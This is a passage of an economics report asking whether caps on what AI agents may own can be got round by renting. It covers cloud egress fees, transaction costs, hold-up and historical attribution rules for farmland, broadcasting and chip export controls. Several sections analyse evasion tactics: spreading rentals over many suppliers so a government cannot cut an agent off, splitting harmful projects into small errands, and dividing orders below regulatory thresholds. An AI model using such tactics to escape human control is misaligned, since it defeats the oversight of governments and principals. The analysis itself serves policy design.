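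If the agent moves its data after one month, it pays $1,120 for that month. If it stays for three years, the cost of leaving adds only about $25 a month. An agent that deletes the data or keeps a copy elsewhere avoids that cost.

The charge can also make the market for processors shallower. Suppose another cloud company rents processors for $0.50 an hour less, but the agent would first have to move its ten terabytes there. Moving saves money only if the job takes more than about 1,800 processor-hours. For smaller jobs, the agent is better off renting from the company that already stores its data.

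When moving very large stores of data, time may be a bigger obstacle than money. Sending ten petabytes over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection would take about three months. An owner of the drives could instead move them by lorry.

Suppliers and lawmakers have reduced part of the cost of moving data between clouds. In 2024 Google, Amazon and Microsoft each said they would waive the charge for customers moving all their data to another supplier, and the European Union's Data Act requires suppliers to stop charging customers to switch by January 2027. The waivers don't help an agent that keeps its data in one cloud and regularly uses processors in another.

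### Services bought per call

Many services are sold by the request. An agent can pay for a single answer from a model, one search of a company register, one bank transfer or one parcel delivery. It would rarely want to own the bank or the courier company, so for most of these services an ownership cap rules out nothing the agent would have bought.

Data are an exception, because an agent may be able to buy a whole dataset. Imagine a dataset of one million records that costs $50,000 to buy outright or $0.10 per record to use. An agent that needs 20,000 records pays $2,000 and has no reason to buy the dataset. An agent that needs all one million has to pay $100,000 under the cap, twice the purchase price. The cap raises an agent's costs only if the agent needs more than half of the records.

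Payment used to be awkward because an agent usually had to borrow a person's card or account. *Payouts.com And Casper Build On-Chain Rails For AI Agent Payments* (Faridi, 2026) describes x402, a protocol that lets an agent pay for digital goods and services directly. It uses a long-neglected web status code, 402 "Payment Required". When an agent requests something, the server replies with a price. The agent then repeats the request with payment attached, and the server delivers. The agent still needs a funded wallet, but it doesn't need an account with every seller. This makes purchases of a few cents practical, although it doesn't increase the supply sellers have available.

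Deliveries are slower because somebody has to travel. In The Decoder's account, an agent called Adi offered the WIRED reporter $110 to take flowers and marketing material to the AI company Anthropic. When he hesitated, the agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours. A courier company with many drivers could have sent someone else.

### Buying the result instead of the input

If a cap forbids an agent to own vans, the agent can rent one, or it can pay a courier to deliver its parcels and not use a van itself. It can buy laboratory tests, translations and calculations in the same way. An agent can therefore get around a list of forbidden assets by buying services, without renting anything on the list.

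This matters most for a cap that tries to close the rental route. Suppose a rule counts rented processors as if the agent owned them and sets the limit at zero. The agent needs a calculation that takes 40,000 processor-hours. With its own processors, at $2.00 an hour, the calculation would cost $80,000. A contractor who rents processors at $2.50 and adds 20 per cent for its trouble would charge $120,000 for the answer. For the same money, the agent gets a third fewer calculations than an owner would. If the rule allowed renting, it would get a fifth fewer. In general,

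bite = 1 − cost of producing the result with owned inputs / price of the finished result

The ban on renting adds only about 13 percentage points to the bite, because the contractor does the renting instead.

Agents have begun to sell results to each other. Ramesh (2026), in *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other*, reports on a network where software agents build lasting reputations and settle very small payments automatically. *Diagon* (2026) studies an extreme case, an experimental market where each agent must hire others for every task its principal gives it. The agent posts each task as a contract, and other agents submit sealed bids with a price and a written proposal. If nobody bids, the payment rises until an agent accepts. An agent can therefore get its tasks done without producing anything for itself, as long as it can pay and others have the capacity.

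That last condition restricts real agents too. Someone has to own the processors or the van, so the market for results cannot stay deep for long when the inputs run out. In the spring shortage of 2026, a contractor without its own processors would have found the same suppliers sold out, while one that had reserved processors the previous autumn could have sold results at a high price.

The client must also be able to describe the result and check it. It is easy to check whether a parcel has arrived, but a legal strategy may look sound for years before it fails, so an agent may prefer to control how such work is done. The cap may also forbid the agent from taking ownership of a result that is itself an asset, such as a trained model or an invention. The agent could instead pay for each use of the model, at whatever price the contractor sets.

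Contractors can refuse a job because they dislike its purpose only if they recognize that purpose. The JURIST commentary raises the concern that an agent could divide a harmful project into small errands for people who never see the whole. Refusals by individual suppliers are therefore an uncertain check, and a cap on assets does not make that check more reliable.

### How the markets compare

In the table below, "no evidence" means that the studies and price lists above give no usable figure. The entries for computing power summarize the rental market in 2026.

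| Resource | Depth | Price transparency | Speed of hire | Largest feasible order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Very low in the spring, higher by December | Medium: many advertised prices, but private contracts | Minutes if machines are idle, months for large orders | 24,000 to 48,000 processors or more, on leases of several years |
| Routine remote labour | High: more than four applications per place | High: posted pay | No evidence | Listings for 500 workers, but only about 22 places filled on average in the nine partly filled listings |
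| Local errands | Depends on the town | High: posted pay | No evidence | No evidence |
| Skilled freelance work | High overall, low in narrow fields | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence for a single client; $914 million a quarter across Upwork |
| Trusted and licensed roles | Probably very low | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Storage | High for ordinary users | High: published prices, including the charge for leaving | Minutes | No evidence for the very largest orders |
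| Model calls | High, up to the supplier's limits | High: published price per token | Seconds, once the agent has access | The supplier's limit for that customer |
| Data and payments per call | No evidence | High where the server states a price | Seconds | No evidence |
| Finished results | No higher for long than the depth of the inputs | No evidence | Depends on the task | No evidence |

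## What renting lacks compared with owning

An agent that can rent everything it needs may still be worse off than an owner. The objection's fourth premise is that rented resources do what owned ones do, but large companies behave as if this were partly false. Eisfeldt and Rampini estimate that the largest American manufacturers rented only about 11 per cent of their capital, although leasing firms would presumably have welcomed them as customers. Cheap credit explains some of this. Contracts also cost money to make, and a supplier keeps certain powers over whatever it rents out. Here too, the cap covers processors but not money.

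### Why firms exist if markets can supply everything

Economists in the 1930s usually described prices as coordinating the economy, with workers moving into trades that paid more. Coase (1937) pointed out in *The Nature of the Firm* that a worker who changes departments inside a company moves because a manager orders it. He asked why anyone sets up a company when the market could in principle arrange the same work. Lancashire cotton weaving, unlike most industries, worked this way. Weavers could rent power and workshop space and get looms and yarn on credit, so they could make cloth while owning almost nothing.

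Coase answers that using a market has costs. Buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. One long contract saves the cost of making several short ones, but buyers can't forecast exactly what they will need over a long period, so the contract sets general limits and lets them decide the details later. Coase says that when a buyer directs resources in this way, the relationship may amount to a firm.

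This argument is stronger against short rentals than against renting in general. A developer with a five-year lease on a whole cluster rarely needs the rental market, but an agent that rents by the hour has to return to it every time its plans change.

Coase also observed that a sales tax applies to exchanges between firms but not to the same transfers within a firm, which encourages firms to grow. An ownership cap has the opposite effect, because it makes an agent rent even when owning would be cheaper.

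*Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson, 2009) argues that simple market contracts work better for generic assets than for specific ones, which lose productive value when moved to another use or user. With a specific asset, a buyer who had many bidders for the first contract may find only a few at renewal, and this dependence can grow during the contract as people learn the job. By 2006 economists had run more than 800 empirical tests of the theory. Williamson describes the results as broadly supportive, though he is the theory's leading advocate.

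Williamson also warns that anyone can find a transaction cost to explain any outcome after the fact, so a cost matters only if it differs between the alternatives. An agent that owns processors also has to find a seller, get floor space and pay technicians, so the comparison should include only the difference between its costs and a renter's.

### When the supplier raises the price

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, show how a renter can force down the rent on an asset that is worth less to other customers. In their example, a publisher leases a printing press for $5,500 a day, which just covers the owner's fixed costs of $4,000 and running costs of $1,500. The only other local customer would pay $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can demand a rent cut of almost $2,000 a day, and the owner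 would still do better to accept than to switch customers.

If no other press is available quickly, the press owner can also demand more money from the publisher by alleging breakdowns or unusual maintenance costs. The owner's threat to remove the press is credible, even if removing it would break the contract, because a newspaper loses so much during any delay. Economists call this kind of pressure hold-up.

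An agent could face the same problem. Suppose it rents 4,000 processors at $2.50 an hour and rewrites its software to suit one supplier's networking and storage. When the contract comes up for renewal, the agent has 8 million processor-hours of work left, and moving to another supplier would cost $4 million in new software, testing and lost time. The supplier raises the rent to $2.99. Staying costs an extra $3.92 million, slightly less than moving, so the agent stays. With $10,000 an hour to spend, it can now rent about 3,340 processors. If the user cost is still $2.00, the bite of a ban on owning has risen from 20 per cent to 33 per cent.

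The most that the supplier can add is

largest rise per processor-hour = cost of switching / processor-hours still needed

If the agent had only 1 million processor-hours of work left, the supplier could add up to $4.00 an hour, provided the work was worth that much to the agent. The supplier can extract the same total, $4 million, in both cases. An agent that already owned enough processors would not face this demand, although the chip's manufacturer might try something similar when the agent needed more.

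How exposed an agent is depends on its work. Klein and colleagues noted that newspaper publishers generally owned their presses, while book publishers generally did not, because a book can wait and be printed anywhere in the country. An agent running a calculation with no deadline on any standard processor is like the book publisher, while one running a service that customers use every minute, built around one supplier's storage, is more like the newspaper publisher. *The Headless Firm* (2026) similarly predicts that the cost of moving a company's core records will keep many activities tied together, even if AI makes the rest easier to buy from outside.

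The agent can protect itself by fixing the rent for the whole project before it adapts its software. It can also keep the software portable at some loss of performance, which Williamson would call reducing the specificity. If portable software ran 5 per cent slower, the agent would in effect pay $2.63 an hour and the bite would be 24 per cent. That is a modest increase to avoid the risk of a 33 per cent bite.

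A long contract still leaves some risk. In 1919 General Motors signed a ten-year contract with Fisher Body for closed car bodies, at cost plus 17.6 per cent. Demand for closed bodies then rose sharply. In Klein and colleagues' account, General Motors came to think the price was much too high, and Fisher refused to build its plants next to General Motors' own. General Motors bought the rest of Fisher in 1926. An agent could not buy out its supplier like this if its cap also covered company shares.

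Suppliers also have a reason to treat customers fairly, because a customer they exploit may rent from someone else next time. This protects an agent that rents every year much better than one that will finish its project next month and never return.

### What each contract costs

Transaction costs have five parts. Search means finding a supplier with free machines and learning its price, and bargaining means agreeing on terms. Identity checks establish who will pay and who is responsible for any misuse. The agent then has to monitor whether the processors are as fast and available as the supplier promised, and enforce the contract if they are not.

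Enforcing a rental contract in court can take years, which is little help to an agent that needs its processors this week. When Westinghouse cancelled its contracts to supply uranium, its customers sued. Klein and colleagues report that the lawsuits were still unresolved nearly three years later, and that the customers who settled had accepted much less than the contracts entitled them to.

Many of these costs depend on the number of contracts and hardly at all on their length. Suppose all five parts come to $500 per contract. The full price is then

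full price per processor-hour = rent + cost of the contract / (processors × hours)

The table shows how this affects an agent that hires ten processors at $2.50 an hour. An owner's user cost is still $2.00.

| Length of hire | Contract cost per processor-hour | Full price per processor-hour | Bite of a ban on owning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | $50.00 | $52.50 | 96% |
| One day | $2.08 | $4.58 | 56% |
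| 30 days | $0.07 | $2.57 | 22% |
| One year | $0.01 | $2.51 | 20% |

Large orders also spread the cost. An agent that hires a thousand processors for four hours pays only 12.5 cents extra per processor-hour.

The first row exaggerates the problem for most agents, because a customer of a large cloud company pays most of these costs when it opens an account. After that, renting another hour takes a single automated request. The $500 figure is more realistic for an agent that uses a new supplier each time or negotiates terms privately.

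Owners have transaction costs too. If buying a processor and reselling it a year later cost $1,500 in fees and effort, the user cost would rise by $0.17 an hour and the bite on a one-year hire would fall from 20 to about 13 per cent. Gavazza's figure of 16 per cent for selling an aircraft suggests that $1,500, or 5 per cent of the price of a $30,000 processor, is not too high an estimate.

### When the supplier takes the resource back

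A supplier can end a rental if the contract allows it, refuse to renew, or cut off the customer under an official order. A cap that pushes an agent from owning to renting can therefore make the agent's power easier to remove without reducing the number of processors it uses. Bite does not measure this difference, because two agents with 4,000 processors each have the same attainable use today, even if one rents from a supplier that could cut it off within minutes and the other keeps its machines in its own locked building.

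The authorities have to find an owned machine before they can seize it, whereas a supplier already has possession of a rented one. An owner that keeps its processors in someone else's data centre is in between, because the data centre's operator can disconnect them.

Suppose a government wants to stop an agent that uses 4,000 processors, and any supplier the government contacts has a 90 per cent chance of complying within a day. If the agent rents all its processors from one supplier, it has a 90 per cent chance of losing them all within a day.

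Now suppose the agent rents 80 processors from each of fifty suppliers that decide independently. On average, about 45 comply within the day and the agent keeps around 400 processors, the same average as with one supplier. With one supplier, however, the agent usually stops completely, while the chance that all fifty comply within the day is about half of one per cent. The government also has to identify all fifty suppliers, and the agent may try to hire replacement processors from those that have not yet complied.

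Spreading the work over fifty contracts at $500 each adds $25,000 in paperwork, which is small next to a bill of $7.2 million for 30 days of processor time. The technical obstacle is larger. Processors that train one AI model together usually need fast connections, so the agent has to rent them in one place. Jobs that split into independent pieces are much easier to spread.

Large cloud companies often lease clusters from smaller ones, so an agent that rents from fifty suppliers may depend on far fewer owners. If two companies owned all the machines, orders to those two would have an 81 per cent chance of stopping the agent within a day. An agent that runs on a closed model also depends on a single developer, and it stops when that developer refuses its calls, wherever its processors come from.

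Automatic renewal makes withdrawal less likely. If the supplier has to approve each monthly renewal, an agent that nobody approves stops within a month. If contracts instead renew automatically and the supplier reviews a random tenth of its accounts each month, the agent has a 28 per cent chance of running for a whole year without a review. A five-year lease that the supplier cannot end early gives the agent most of an owner's security, at least until a court or government intervenes.

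A supplier also has to be willing to drop the agent. In a shortage, it can rent the machines to another customer almost at once. When many processors stand idle, dropping the agent could cost it most of that $7.2 million a month. The threat of withdrawal is therefore more credible in a market like that of spring 2026 than during a glut.

An ownership cap can make an agent easier to stop only if the agent would otherwise have owned what it rents. A supplier that can cut off an agent may also use that power to raise the rent, which is the hold-up problem.

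### Identity checks and the principal's account

An agent cannot be a party to a contract and has no birth date or tax number, so a supplier has to check the identity of its principal or company instead. Arbel and colleagues use the term "thin" identification for connecting each AI system's actions to a human principal, and compare it to the know-your-customer rules for banks. The American rule they cite requires a bank to collect a customer's name, address and identification number before opening an account, plus a date of birth if the customer is a person, and then to verify the customer's identity.

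Cloud companies that take payment by card or bank transfer benefit from the bank's check, and may ask for more information before they extend credit or release scarce processors. These checks add very little to each hire for a principal with an established account. For a newcomer, the delay may be a greater burden than the fee. Suppose a calculation needs 40,000 processor-hours and a new supplier takes two days to approve the account. An agent that then rents 4,000 processors finishes after 58 hours, while an agent that already owned 5,000 would have finished after eight. A first-time buyer of processors would also have to wait, probably for longer, so the delay puts a renter at a disadvantage only against an agent that bought its machines in advance. A renter could also avoid the delay by opening its account in advance.

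When an agent relies on its principal's account, the principal can restrict or close that account. If several agents share the account and one misuses it, the supplier may cut them all off. This risk gives the principal a reason to supervise its agents, and sharing an account makes the whole group easier to stop.

Supervision can slow hiring. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) imagines a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website. Kolt asks whether and how often the agent should seek the user's consent, and whether it may delegate parts of the work to other agents. An agent that compares a hundred quotes in a minute gains little from its speed if it has to wait until morning for approval. But a principal that gives blanket approval may not notice a bad contract for weeks. Kolt doubts that ordinary monitoring and enforcement will work well for agents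 that act very quickly and make decisions people cannot interpret.

Technical standards may make some checks easier for a supplier. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) lists one, ERC-8004, as a way to establish whether an agent is who it claims to be and whether it has behaved well. But a good record does not give the supplier anyone to sue. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) similarly argues that agents make it cheaper to buy AI work in a market, but that someone still has to review the result and take responsibility for it, and that the company running the model may not be the one holding the evidence needed to do so.

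### Agents that make markets cheaper to use

If renting is inferior mainly because contracts are expensive, AI agents may remove much of the disadvantage themselves. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. An agent can request many quotes at once and bargain with all the suppliers in parallel. Because it costs little to run, it can also start early, as in the paper's example of an agent that begins negotiating summer 2027 rentals in January 2026. The paper covers markets in general and does not discuss ownership caps, but its argument implies that a cap would constrain agents less as they improve.

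The effect would be largest for short, small hires. If the cost of a contract fell from $500 to $5, hiring ten processors for one hour would cost $3.00 per processor-hour instead of $52.50, and the bite would fall from 96 to 33 per cent. On a one-year hire it would stay at about 20 per cent, because almost all of that comes from the $0.50 gap between the rent and the user cost. Agents could narrow the gap only by reducing the suppliers' costs or increasing competition between them. They might also make owning cheaper, for example by finding a buyer for a used processor in a day, so better agents could raise or lower the bite for long-term users.

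Shahidi and colleagues themselves give several reasons for caution. When applying for a job takes almost no effort, employers receive too many applications to choose easily, and suppliers of processors could have the same trouble with requests for quotes. Price differences between sellers largely persisted after the internet arrived, though many economists had expected it to eliminate them. Sellers may respond to well-informed agents by making their prices harder to compare. Some websites already try to keep agents out through their terms of service or lawsuits, and the internet company Cloudflare lets site owners charge agents for access.

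*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which AI assistants bought from other AI agents representing invented restaurants and contractors. The best models came close to the ideal result only when the search system worked perfectly, and they did much worse as the market grew. All the models tended to accept the first proposal they received, which made answering quickly 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as offering better quality. Where advertised rents vary as widely as they did for H100s in 2026, an agent that takes the first offer could lose far more than it saves on search.

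Agents can repeat such mistakes on a large scale. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) notes that a company can use AI to bargain with suppliers that were never worth negotiating with one by one, but that systematic errors then spread across all those deals. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites earlier research in which negotiating agents overspent and made unreasonable deals. Much of this evidence comes from older, weaker models, so it is more useful for showing where agents can fail than for estimating how often they fail now.

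Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents with real goods. In December 2025 the company gave 69 employees $100 each, and its model Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded on an office message board without asking anyone for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods in person. The participants rated the deals about equally fair to both sides, though one ended up with a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

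This is good evidence that agents can make it worthwhile to bargain over very small sums, since the median price in the experiment was only $12. Anthropic also ran parallel markets in which some people had a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than Claude Haiku 4.5. Bargaining can therefore become easier while one side gets worse prices. An agent that rents processors from a supplier with a stronger negotiating model might pay a higher rent than before, although standard processors with published prices leave less to negotiate than a second-hand bicycle does.

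*Project Deal* was a much weaker test of the other transaction costs. Everyone worked for the same company, so the buyers knew who the sellers were and could find them the next day if something was wrong. Nobody had to check a stranger's identity, monitor a service for a year or sue a supplier in another country. The purchases were also simple and one-off, so sellers had no chance to raise the price after a buyer had come to depend on what they sold.

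Suppliers would also have less power to stop an agent by cutting it off if agents could find replacements more easily. If one of an agent's fifty suppliers cuts it off, the agent loses 13,440 processor-hours if it takes a week to replace the 80 lost processors, but at most 80 if it replaces them within an hour. Most of its suppliers would have to refuse it at about the same time to stop it, and they could do that only if their identity checks let them recognize the same agent or principal.

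## Ownership limits on farmland, broadcasting stations and AI chips

In at least three industries, people have rented what an American ownership limit kept them from owning. Farmers leased land, broadcasters ran other companies' stations under contract, and Chinese AI companies rented chips in foreign data centres. None of the limits was measured in money. In each case, the government eventually adopted an attribution rule, which treats a leased or contractually controlled asset as if the user owned it.

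These cases test, in real markets, the objection that people can get around ownership caps by renting, but they are not a fair sample. If nobody could rent around a limit, regulators would have had no reason to rewrite it, so it would be easy to overlook.

### Subsidised water for 160 acres

Under the Reclamation Act of 1902, the federal government brought irrigation water to dry land in the American West. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Reclamation Reform Act of 1982 (RRA)*, the 1902 act promoted family farming and limited speculation in land that irrigation would benefit. Each person could receive this water for up to 160 acres they owned, so a married couple could receive it for up to 320 acres.

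LeVeen (1983), in *A Political Economic Analysis of the 1982 Reclamation Act*, reports that most irrigation districts repaid at most 30 per cent of the full cost of their water, and some less than 10 per cent. The largest part of the subsidy was that they paid no interest on the government's construction spending.

The limit applied only to land that a farmer owned, so a couple with 320 acres could lease thousands more from their neighbours. The whole farm received subsidised water as long as each neighbour was within the limit.

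A government survey of 8.45 million acres found that farmers leased 37 per cent of them. The table groups the survey's figures by farm size.

| Size of farm | Number of farms | Acres farmed | Share leased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 160 acres | 35,500 | 1.95 million | 21% |
| 161–320 acres | 5,800 | 1.34 million | 32% |
| 321–960 acres | 5,100 | 2.50 million | 41% |
| 961–1,920 acres | 800 | 1.04 million | 38% |
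| More than 1,920 acres | 435 | 1.62 million | 56% |

The largest farms leased more than half of their land, while the largest American manufacturers, which faced no ownership limit, rented a smaller share of their capital than small manufacturers did. This suggests that the limit pushed big farms into leasing, but the evidence is weak because land suits many tenants and big farms might have leased heavily anyway.

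Leasing was probably not the only way past the limit. The farms above 1,920 acres also averaged about 1,640 acres that they did not lease, five times what a couple could own with subsidised water. Some may have combined several owners' land, and others may have held exempt land.

Farms grew largest in California's Westlands Water District, where operations averaging 6,000 acres, nearly nineteen times a couple's limit, worked 70 per cent of the land. The limit cannot have done much to keep those farms small. The limit may still have affected who earned money from the land, because the owners of the leased acres collected rent. In another Californian district, Arvin-Edison, rent averaged about $100 an acre per year in the early 1980s.

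### A price penalty instead of a cap

In 1982 Congress raised the ownership limit to 960 acres for a family or a small company, and began to count leased land. A farm could still be any size, but it had to pay the full cost of the water it used on land above 960 acres, owned or leased, including interest and all running costs.

Districts could keep their old contracts, but from 1987 a family there would pay the full cost on any land above 320 acres. LeVeen expected this to force most districts to accept the new terms. If every district did and farms stayed the same size, about 16 per cent of the surveyed land would lose its subsidy. Landowners in California's Imperial Valley won an exemption from both the acreage limit and the new prices.

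Paying more for water above 960 acres is different from being forbidden to farm it. In LeVeen's example, a Westlands farm can afford an average of $35 for an acre-foot of water, which is enough to cover an acre to a depth of one foot. Subsidised water costs $25 and full-cost water costs $60. If every acre gets the same amount of water, a farm that adds *x* acres to its subsidised 960 pays an average price of

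(960 × 25 + *x* × 60) / (960 + *x*)

The average reaches $35 when *x* is 384, for a total of 1,344 acres. (LeVeen prints 392, which would put the average slightly above $35.) A cap would have limited the same farm to 960 acres.

The farm loses money on those 384 acres because it pays $60 for water worth $35 to it. It covers the loss with the profit from its subsidised land. A farmer interested only in profit would not do this, but one who wanted a bigger farm for its own sake could. An AI agent that wants resources more than profit could spend its surplus the same way.

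The penalty also weakens when farming becomes more profitable. If a farm could afford an average of $50, it could add 2,400 acres, and at $60 there would be no limit. The penalty was stronger in some projects than in others. LeVeen reports that full-cost pricing would add $60 an acre-foot in the Altus-Lugert project but only $1 in the Truckee-Carson project.

The penalty looked severe for the biggest Westlands farms. A 6,000-acre farm would pay an average of $54.40 for water but could afford only $35. In Arvin-Edison, full-cost water would add $129 an acre to production costs, more than a landlord could offset by charging no rent. LeVeen therefore expected the large farms to break up, but Charles Moore, in a companion article, expected landowners to pay the higher price.

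But a large farm could avoid both by dividing only on paper. The limit applied to each landholding, so one farm could consist of several holdings that each claimed subsidised water for up to 960 acres. For example, seven relatives could each hold 857 acres of a 6,000-acre farm and hire the same manager. The farm would operate as before but save $35 an acre-foot on the 5,040 acres above the limit, or $176,400 a year for each foot of water it applied.

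GAO's *Water Subsidies* (1989), a report by Congress's auditors, proposed closing this gap by applying the limit to farms as well as landholdings. Any group of holdings farmed as a unit would count as one farm. The government could presume that holdings were farmed as a unit if they shared features such as management or financing, and the farmer could offer evidence against this. The proposal also covered farms run by a trustee for several beneficiaries.

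More than five years later, the relevant committees of Congress had no plans to adopt it. The Bureau of Reclamation separately requires certain farm operations above 960 acres to provide information, but reporting a farm's size does not by itself raise the price of its water.

### Stations that other companies run

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) limits how many radio and television stations one company may own, so that stations compete and offer different points of view. In 1992 it loosened the radio limits because many stations were in financial trouble. More than half had lost money in 1990, and almost 300 were off the air.

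The FCC's *Revision of Radio Rules and Policies* (1992) raised the national ownership limit from 12 AM and 12 FM stations to 18 of each, and to 20 of each after two years. In a local market with at least 15 stations, one owner could hold two AM and two FM stations if their combined audience share was not too large.

A company that had reached its ownership limit could still run another station under contract. In a time brokerage agreement, the station's owner sells blocks of airtime to a broker, which supplies the programmes and sells the advertising that runs with them. The owner keeps the licence, so before 1992 the station did not count towards the broker's limit.

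The 1992 order changed this for brokers that already had a station in the same area. If such a broker supplied more than 15 per cent of another station's programming, the whole station counted as the broker's own. For a station that broadcasts around the clock, 15 per cent is about 25 hours a week. Stations also had to keep these contracts in files open to the public, and to send the FCC those that counted as ownership.

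The FCC extended the rule to television in 1999 but did not count joint sales agreements, in which a broker sells a station's advertising without supplying its programmes. It thought these agreements gave the broker too little influence over the station and might keep small stations on the air.

In a 2002 case, the Ackerley Group combined the two kinds of contract. According to the FCC's *Rules and Policies Concerning Attribution of Joint Sales Agreements* (2004), Ackerley limited its programming on a television station to exactly 15 per cent, the most it could supply without the station counting as its own. A second contract gave Ackerley the advertising revenue from the station's other non-network programmes, so the station's owner had no financial reason to reject Ackerley's suggestions for the remaining 85 per cent. The FCC decided that the two contracts together amounted to control of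 more than 15 per cent, and counted the station as Ackerley's.

The FCC then wrote a general rule for advertising contracts. Each new rule used the same threshold and applied to stations in the same local market.

| Year | Type of station | What a broker had to supply or sell for the station to count as its own |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Radio | More than 15% of airtime |
| 1999 | Television | More than 15% of airtime |
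| 2003 | Radio | More than 15% of advertising time |
| 2014 | Television | More than 15% of advertising time |

By 2014 the FCC had strong evidence that companies were making full use of advertising contracts. In 2012 and 2013 its staff reviewed 22 deals for the sale of 31 television stations that included a joint sales agreement. The FCC's *2014 Quadrennial Regulatory Review* (2014) reports that in every deal the broker would sell all of the station's advertising. All 22 also included something like an option to buy the station later. Joint sales agreements like these typically lasted at least five years, and many came with agreements to share offices or technical staff.

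Broadcasters argued that these contracts did not give the broker enough influence to justify counting the station. The FCC replied that a broker's income depends on how many people watch, so the broker has a strong incentive to influence what the station shows. It also rejected the idea that a station was independent if it kept at least 70 per cent of its advertising revenue. If a station's advertising brings in $10 million a year and the broker keeps 30 per cent, the broker earns only $3 million but may still set the price of all the advertising.

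The US Justice Department supported the new rule. It argued that a company selling advertising for two competing stations had much the same incentives as one that owned both, and that ignoring these contracts could let companies get around the ownership limits.

A federal appeals court struck down the television advertising rule in 2016 because the FCC had not first completed a required review of its ownership limits. The FCC readopted the rule that year and repealed it in 2017. The appeals court overturned the repeal in 2019, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2021 in *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project*. Companies could again sell all of a television station's advertising without the station counting as theirs. The repeal did not affect the rules on programming.

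### American chips for rent outside China

The United States does not limit how many AI chips a company may own, but it requires a licence to send advanced chips to China and certain other countries. The requirement also covers chips sent anywhere else for a company if it or its ultimate parent is based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. For a company that cannot get a licence, the rule works like an ownership cap of zero on the newest American chips.

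Such a company could still rent the same chips over the internet from a data centre in, say, Malaysia. The EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) reports estimates by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that China could rent computing power equivalent to about a million H100s in this way by the end of 2026, with a range from 680,000 to 1.46 million. The projection for the end of 2027 is 2.8 million, with a range from 1.97 million to 3.91 million.

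These are large amounts even for the international rental market. At $2.74 an hour, the price of completed H100 rentals in October 2026, renting a million H100s would cost about $24 billion a year. Chinese renters may pay more or less than that, since many probably use other chips under private contracts. The government has not published its own estimate of how much they rent.

Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, was one of the suppliers under investigation. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and says that some of the chips may have gone to China. If so, Megaspeed may have offered both a legal and an illegal way around the limit.

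In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the government power over this kind of rental. The bill had not become law by early December, but companies were already responding to the prospect of tighter rules. On 12 November, International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that a major Chinese cloud company had discussed reserving overseas capacity before any new restrictions arrived. Other companies had also approached data centres, and smaller AI laboratories were considering doing the same. An agent that expected an attribution rule would have the same reason to sign a long lease early, unless the rule also covered existing leases.

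### The rule of 16 November 2026

Four days later, the Commerce Department released its own rule. It was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November as an interim rule, with public comments open until 19 January 2027.

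Under the rule set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to a company from a restricted country. As with chip sales, a company's nationality depends on where it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

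A data centre may also need a licence if it starts serving such companies after receiving the chips. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence, or they may face restrictions on future exports. Chinese companies may have gained little by rushing to reserve capacity early, because the rule covers existing contracts as well as new ones.

The rule defines a significant amount by how fast the chips can calculate, not how many hours the customer uses them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Data centres count together if their operators have linked them to share work and data as a single system.

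Splitting orders between unlinked data centres would work for a small renter but not a very large one. A company that wanted 3,000 H100s could rent 750 in each of four unlinked data centres, provided that none served other customers from restricted countries. Chinese companies would need more than 1,300 such data centres to rent a million H100s, and they could not easily train one large model across them.

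To reduce smuggling, the rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It exempts companies that have American headquarters or an American parent.

It is too early to measure the results, but *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) relays reports that data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and that banks had paused loans for related projects. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia to its list of foreign firms subject to special export restrictions.

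Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that tough enforcement could leave the United States with 12 times as much installed computing power in 2027 as Chinese firms could use, instead of 6 times. If the American amount stayed the same, Chinese firms would lose half of the computing power they could otherwise use. The estimate also includes stopping smuggling and withdrawing the licences under which China can buy Nvidia's H200 chips, so closing the rental route alone would remove less than half.

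### Objections from industry and gaps in the chip rule

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others in the technology industry argue that tighter controls would push China to develop its own chips faster. On this view, it is better to keep Chinese companies dependent on American computing power, which American suppliers could later withdraw.

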